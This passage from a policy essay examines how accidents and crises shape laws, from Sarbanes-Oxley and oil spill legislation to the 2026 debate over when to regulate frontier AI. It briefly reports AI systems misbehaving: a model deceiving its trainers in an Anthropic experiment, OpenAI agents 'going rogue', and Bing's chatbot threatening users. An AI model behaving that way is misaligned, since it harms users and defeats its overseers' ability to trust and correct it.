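Another provision banned accounting firms from selling many consulting services to companies they audited. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, had sought a broad ban for years and settled for a partial one in November 2000. The 2002 Act banned two services that he had failed to get into that rule. A third provision began in both chambers' bills as a requirement to disclose company loans to executives. The Senate turned it into a ban on those loans through a floor amendment, without debate. Romano thinks Congress should require periodic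 review of any law it passes in a crisis.

Her opponents dispute her conclusions more than the history. Langevoort (2007), in *The Social Construction of Sarbanes-Oxley*, points out that the same events can be read more favorably, with legislators using a brief period of public attention to overcome the lobbying that normally blocks reform. Enron alone would, by most accounts, have led to only marginal changes, and the House's April 2002 bill stalled until WorldCom collapsed that summer.

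Langevoort agrees with Romano about the loan ban but notes that the SEC soon interpreted it narrowly. He also cites evidence that consulting fees are in fact associated with worse audits in companies where managers face weak oversight. He attributes the Act's unexpectedly high costs more to how regulators and auditors applied it than to its text. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the drafting was uneven and that nobody yet had definitive data on costs and benefits, but thinks the Act improved how companies were run.

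Romano makes a strong case that the provisions were old, but a weaker one that they were bad. The studies compare companies that chose different arrangements, and well-run companies may choose differently, as she acknowledges. Stock exchanges had also required independent audit committees since 1999, so that clause changed less than it appears to. Nor is an old provision necessarily a bad one. The 1962 drug law's rule on effectiveness was also an old proposal with no connection to the thalidomide scandal, and it has lasted for more than 60 years.

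### How often laws reuse old text

Reusing old text is normal in Congress even without an accident. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) measured it in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*. They split 28,891 versions of the 11,081 bills introduced in 2009 and 2010 into sections, then used software to search for matching passages with a method developed for comparing genes. Human readers judged 3,400 of the matches, and the researchers used those judgments to set a score above which two sections probably shared a policy idea.

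The software found nearly all the real matches in a test, but about a third of the pairs it flagged were false matches, mostly because of standard legal phrases. The researchers then filtered out more of those phrases.

The method matched 312 of the 432 substantive sections of the 2010 health care law known as Obamacare to sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which had become law on their own. About 72% of the law's substantive sections therefore had a forerunner, even though no accident prompted it. So a high share of carried-over text in a law passed after an accident is weak evidence that the accident forced legislators to use whatever text already existed. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, had 266 matches, the second most in that Congress, but it was also 849 pages long.

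Additions need a similar baseline. In the same Congress, 62% of the bills that became law were longer when enacted than when introduced. A pending bill that gains a few clauses after an accident might have gained them anyway, which is another reason to check each clause's date.

A stalled bill can also become law inside another bill. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) call a bill that does this a "hitchhiker" in *More Effective Than We Thought*. Their summary for LegBranch, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, reports that about half of all bills enacted over two decades passed this way. A later working paper, described in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, covers 30 years and finds that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own.

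These methods find shared words, so they miss an idea that someone has reworded, and they cannot always tell which of two bills borrowed from the other. The first two studies also looked for matches only within a single Congress, so they would miss most of the 14-year history of the oil bill.

The reuse of an earlier bill can even cast doubt on a well-known story of a crisis leading to a law. According to LegBranch, Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington wanted a new issue after a difficult reelection, and he took much of the language of the 1966 car safety law from a colleague's bill that had made no progress in his own committee. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, by contrast, mentions the Nader report on unsafe cars as one of the events that supposedly led to federal regulation.

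### Accidents without laws

The largest problem with this kind of evidence is that people remember accidents together with the laws that followed. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in the journal *Natural Resources and Environment*, lists three pairs: chemical waste at Love Canal and the Superfund law, the Bhopal gas leak and a law on emergency planning, and the Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act. A list like that leaves out accidents that no law followed, so it can only confirm that accidents lead to laws.

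In Jones's history, a series of large spills failed to get an oil bill through Congress. In December 1976, two months after the first bill failed, the Argo Merchant ran aground off Nantucket and leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons. The House passed a new bill by 322 to 59, but the Senate did not act until ten days before the session ended in 1978. That year the Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off France. In 1979 the Ixtoc I well off Mexico began the largest spill in history up to then, and in September 1980 the House passed another bill by 288 to 11. Congress then turned to toxic waste and dropped the oil provisions from the Superfund law.

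Someone who studied oil spills in 1985 could therefore have concluded that they do not produce comprehensive laws. The spills of the 1970s were similar in size to the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska or larger, but two happened in foreign waters and the Argo Merchant ran aground outside US territory. None soiled an American coast as visibly as the Exxon Valdez did.

Birkland's research avoids part of the problem because it covers whole classes of disaster, including accidents that led to disappointing policy results. Birkland finds that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, whose effects were hard to see, had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill. According to the abstract of *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, such events have different effects at different times and in different policy areas, which is a reason to be cautious about applying lessons from drugs or aircraft to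 AI.

The table also has only eleven cases, and they are similar. Seven are federal US measures, three are Californian and one is British. In most of them, committees or governors had repeated chances to block or weaken a bill, so the results may reflect American legislatures more than the effect of accidents. Some cases also influenced others. Wilbur Cohen read the history of the 1938 drug law before negotiating the 1962 one, and the drafters of the federal AI bills copied from the states.

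The AI cases are also biased because they are unfinished. The oil bill looked like a failure for 14 years before it passed as the Oil Pollution Act, and counting AI bills less than five months after the OpenAI break-ins will miss any law that takes that long.

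## The argument over when to write AI law

Governments can write AI law before a serious accident, prepare it for use after one, or wait until the harms are clearer. Each choice has defenders, and some people who expect accidents doubt that those accidents will lead to good laws. The historical cases can test these arguments but cannot settle the question for AI.

### Legislating now to produce evidence

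*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that ignorance about AI's dangers is a reason to adopt some kinds of regulation. It distinguishes *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with an AI system, from *process regulation*, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The paper accepts that poor understanding may justify postponing substantive rules, but argues that this lack of understanding makes process rules more urgent because they produce the missing information.

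Casper and colleagues were partly answering Governor Newsom, who had said in his veto of SB 1047 that AI rules must rest on empirical evidence. They think the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, since opponents in court could use the documents against them. They list 15 process rules that would help, from registering frontier models to protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one by February 2025, creating a government institute for AI.

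Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. They want it to start before it knows which rules it will need, and to spend almost without limit, while avoiding strict rules that would slow the industry. They would begin with duties to publish and report information, then add audits.

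The thalidomide case supports both arguments. The 1938 law exempted experimental drugs, so the FDA did not know how widely Merrell had distributed thalidomide. But the law provided for review of new drugs, which gave Frances Kelsey the power to refuse approval. Reporting rules have also worked for self-driving cars. NHTSA's 2021 order let the agency penalize Cruise for an incomplete report.

However, reporting rules cover only the events their drafters defined. California's SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-ins. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, perhaps partly because the scope of the reporting duty was unclear. The case for early disclosure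 rules is strong, but a narrow definition can leave officials as uninformed as before.

### Preparing text for a shock

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that foresight alone will produce international rules. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging, because the United States and China both put national advantage first. They recommend that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements before then. These would settle the main obligations, include modules that negotiators could adapt to the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies.

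Their example is a US-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The text was ready years before countries adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The case shows the value of a ready draft, but a change in politics, not a disaster, made it usable.

Wilkinson and colleagues also compare how governments responded to three crises. Governments adopted lasting reforms after the financial crisis of 2007–08. That crisis had hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had authority. The COVID-19 pandemic was just as urgent but led to few durable international arrangements. Governments argued over its origin, expertise became politicized, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. Three cases are too few to establish which conditions matter. Still, by these criteria the July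 break-ins were a weak prompt for an international agreement, since they injured nobody and did not affect all the major powers equally.

The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, applies the same idea to Congress, claiming that proposals written beforehand determine the content of crisis laws "almost entirely". Besides the USA Patriot Act, the essay has two examples:

- *The 2008 bank rescue.* Its terms grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis.
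- *The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks.* It drew on recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.

Legislators added both the 1938 safety review of new drugs and the 2020 duty to disclose automatic flight systems after the accidents, so "almost entirely" is too strong.

The 1958 aviation act and Britain's 2019 drone order are better evidence for the claim that preparation saves time, but officials had done the preparation for both. Gabsherm concedes that the text in all three of the essay's examples also came from inside government, so outside advocates may gain less from having a draft than from knowing the congressional staff who write bills. The essay recommends building those relationships years ahead and keeping proposals short enough to serve as a starting point for negotiation.

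A ready draft can also do harm if negotiations have already weakened it, as happened with California's SB 243. Advocates preparing for a shock would do better to keep the strong version ready.

### Not counting on a shock

AI safety advocates often use the term "warning shot" for a smaller disaster that alerts people to a larger danger. Holly Elmore, who founded the protest group PauseAI US, thinks it is a mistake to hope for one. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), she writes that such events usually lead to confusion, misattribution or acceptance. She imagines an AI system killing several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power outage and another blames a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on.

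Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognize it quickly and see what to do next. She thinks several chances have already been wasted. For example, AI safety researchers had agreed that a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop, but when such behavior appeared in an Anthropic experiment, they argued over whether it counted. The writer Gwern similarly argues that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event, not something they observe.

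The "jake" poisonings, the oil spills of the 1970s and the first 737 MAX crash give Elmore considerable support. The elixir deaths turned out differently partly because the FDA blamed the law and women's groups were already campaigning for a new one.

The July break-ins only partly fit her prediction. There was little confusion about the cause, and OpenAI itself later asked for binding rules. But Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December. The RubyGems incident and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, which came to light only later, could not have served as warnings at the time.

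One reply to Elmore's essay argues that if public attention comes in bursts, advocates should keep finished proposals ready, avoid claims that would damage their credibility too early, and build relationships before pressing for change. Elmore agreed with the suggestions but answered that nobody can use a burst of attention without persuading people beforehand. *Preparing for a warning shot* accepts that the evidence may be unclear and treats that as a reason to plan for ambiguous events. In practice, the two camps differ mostly over how to divide their effort between drafting legislation and persuading the public.

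Some also worry that a shock will produce the wrong law. Romano criticized the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on those grounds, and the animal-testing provisions in the 1962 drug law are a milder example.

### Waiting for evidence

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make the fullest recent case for waiting in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, arguing that legislators are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Once a statute exists, companies build their business around it, compliance specialists come to depend on it, and inertia keeps even a bad one in place. One large state's mistakes can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard before people understood how flame retardants harmed health. The criticism also applies to disclosure and audit requirements, because an agency without the expertise to read the reports will only collect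 them.

Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on courts, which can apply the law of defamation, negligence and defective products to AI one dispute at a time. Lawsuits also reveal facts that nobody could have predicted. But courts usually act after the harm, which is too late when the harm is a catastrophe. Dickinson and Frazier would allow narrow, temporary statutes where AI creates new risks.

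Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in a bad arrangement. His interviewer, Wiblin, summarizes the danger as rules that address the wrong problem with the wrong tools through the wrong institutions. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, also criticizes broad rules and asks whether a proposed fix targets the point where the risk arises. But Ball, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, supported SB 53 a year later, after new "reasoning" models impressed him.

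SB 1047 shows how quickly an AI rule can go out of date. Winter and Bullock note that within months of its passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. Dickinson and Frazier expect thresholds based on computing power to fail in the opposite way, because ordinary models will eventually cross them. A fixed number may therefore miss cheap but dangerous models while catching large but harmless ones.

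The record on lock-in gives less support to the case for waiting. Weak clauses did last for years, but most of them, like the ban on model aircraft rules, left regulators with too little power. However, accidents tend to expose missing rules, so cases chosen for their accidents will underrepresent rules that were too strict. Peltzman's criticism of the 1962 law, for example, was about useful drugs that nobody develops, a loss that makes no headlines.

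*How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) compares waiting to regulate AI with letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. The government can also intervene without new legislation. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. The company had no formal way to contest the decision, and the powers used were not designed for AI. Waiting for Congress may therefore leave the most advanced models subject to improvised rules rather than none.

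### What AI companies asked for

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national AI safety requirements before adjourning. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reports that the company was worried about AI speeding up its own development, and that the call followed incidents in which OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue. The proposals included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

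Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treated OpenAI's call for such rules as a reversal. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company also backed the FRONTIER Act's outside audits. Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) describes OpenAI as the most supportive company in the Senate Commerce Committee's talks. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would slow down without waiting for Congress.

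Anthropic asked for stricter measures as the year went on. It had supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June, Amodei wrote that the risks had arrived and that the government should regulate frontier models as the FAA regulates aircraft, and require technical testing. In September he called for slowing AI development.

On November 30, shortly before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei set out five principles for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model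 to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that these proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. In August, Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, had accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt rules that suit the company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains how that could happen without bad faith, since the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not.

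Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei from the other side. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

The charge of regulatory capture fits some clauses better than others. The main duties in the state laws and the June draft apply only to large companies, so most startups would escape them. Certification before release would be a greater burden if it also covered smaller developers. A national law that replaced stricter state laws could also benefit large companies, even if it looked demanding. Among the historical cases, the clearest example of capture is the 2018 aviation act, in which Boeing helped loosen its own oversight. The FAA, which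 Amodei holds up as a model, leaves much of the certification work to manufacturers' employees, and an AI regulator could have the same weakness unless the testers were independent.

### Drafting for bad timing

Drafters who cannot choose when a law passes can still make its mistakes cheaper to correct.

Dickinson and Frazier want AI rules to have sunset clauses, which would make them expire unless legislators renew them and put the burden of proof on each rule's supporters. The two cite no record of how earlier sunset clauses performed. The one for the Airways Modernization Board never took effect, because Congress merged the Board into another agency first. The FAA's regular reauthorization is a better test, since the 2018 bill both repealed the ban on model aircraft rules and loosened aircraft certification. An expiry date can make legislators reconsider an old provision, but their decision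 may be worse than keeping it.

None of the laws in the historical cases used time-limited preemption. Bullock thought the June 2026 draft, even with its three-year limit, would block the state laws likely to pass from 2027 to 2029. Since states have legislated on AI more easily than Congress, he feared an inadequate federal framework could last indefinitely. He would accept preemption that replaced state rules only on subjects the federal law covered. Existing vehicle law works roughly this way, and it left California free to suspend Cruise's permits.

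Dickinson and Frazier also suggest sunrise clauses, which delay a duty until a condition is met, such as an agency having the expertise to enforce it. The condition might never be met, as could have happened with the FRONTIER Act's safety assessments, but a fixed backup date would solve this.

**Rulemaking power** is the device with the best evidence behind it. British ministers used an order to enlarge the no-fly zones about two years before Parliament granted the new police powers. Winter and Bullock want an agency to define which AI models a law covers, so that the agency can update the definition. They note that early versions of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and that legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure startups. The EU's AI Act lets regulators update many details, but the statute itself fixes the focus on models, so it is often unclear whether a modified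 model counts as a new one.

Rulemaking can also make vague duties more specific. Illinois requires audits, but its law grants no explicit rulemaking power, and developers choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient, and thinks federal rules on licensing and conflicts of interest could prevent this. In California, Elon Musk's company xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and the state cannot realistically make xAI improve it.

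The same power lets an agency do nothing or weaken a rule, as NHTSA did with its crash-reporting deadline. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* describes a bill that would give the US Department of Labor 180 days to act, so that an unfriendly department could delay enforcement but not block it indefinitely. The effect of a deadline depends heavily on what happens when it passes, as the automatic approvals under the 1938 drug law showed.

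Laws written after an independent investigation tend to address the causes of the accident better, as the 2020 aircraft certification law did. However, investigators cannot make anyone follow their advice, as the NTSB's long wait for an ADS-B In requirement shows.

An AI investigator would also need the power to demand records. In European crisis exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share.

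Romano wants a scheduled review of every law passed in a crisis, and SB 53 requires California officials to recommend updates each year. Dickinson and Frazier warn that a badly designed review becomes "mere bureaucratic pageantry" and say the law should specify who reviews it, by what measures and what findings would trigger a change. There is little evidence that advisory reviews lead to repairs. The 2018 aviation act ordered an expert review of delegated certification, but Congress cut delegation back only after two crashes. In 1962, Congress ordered a review of drugs the FDA had approved for safety alone. That review had more force because the FDA could withdraw a drug that failed it.
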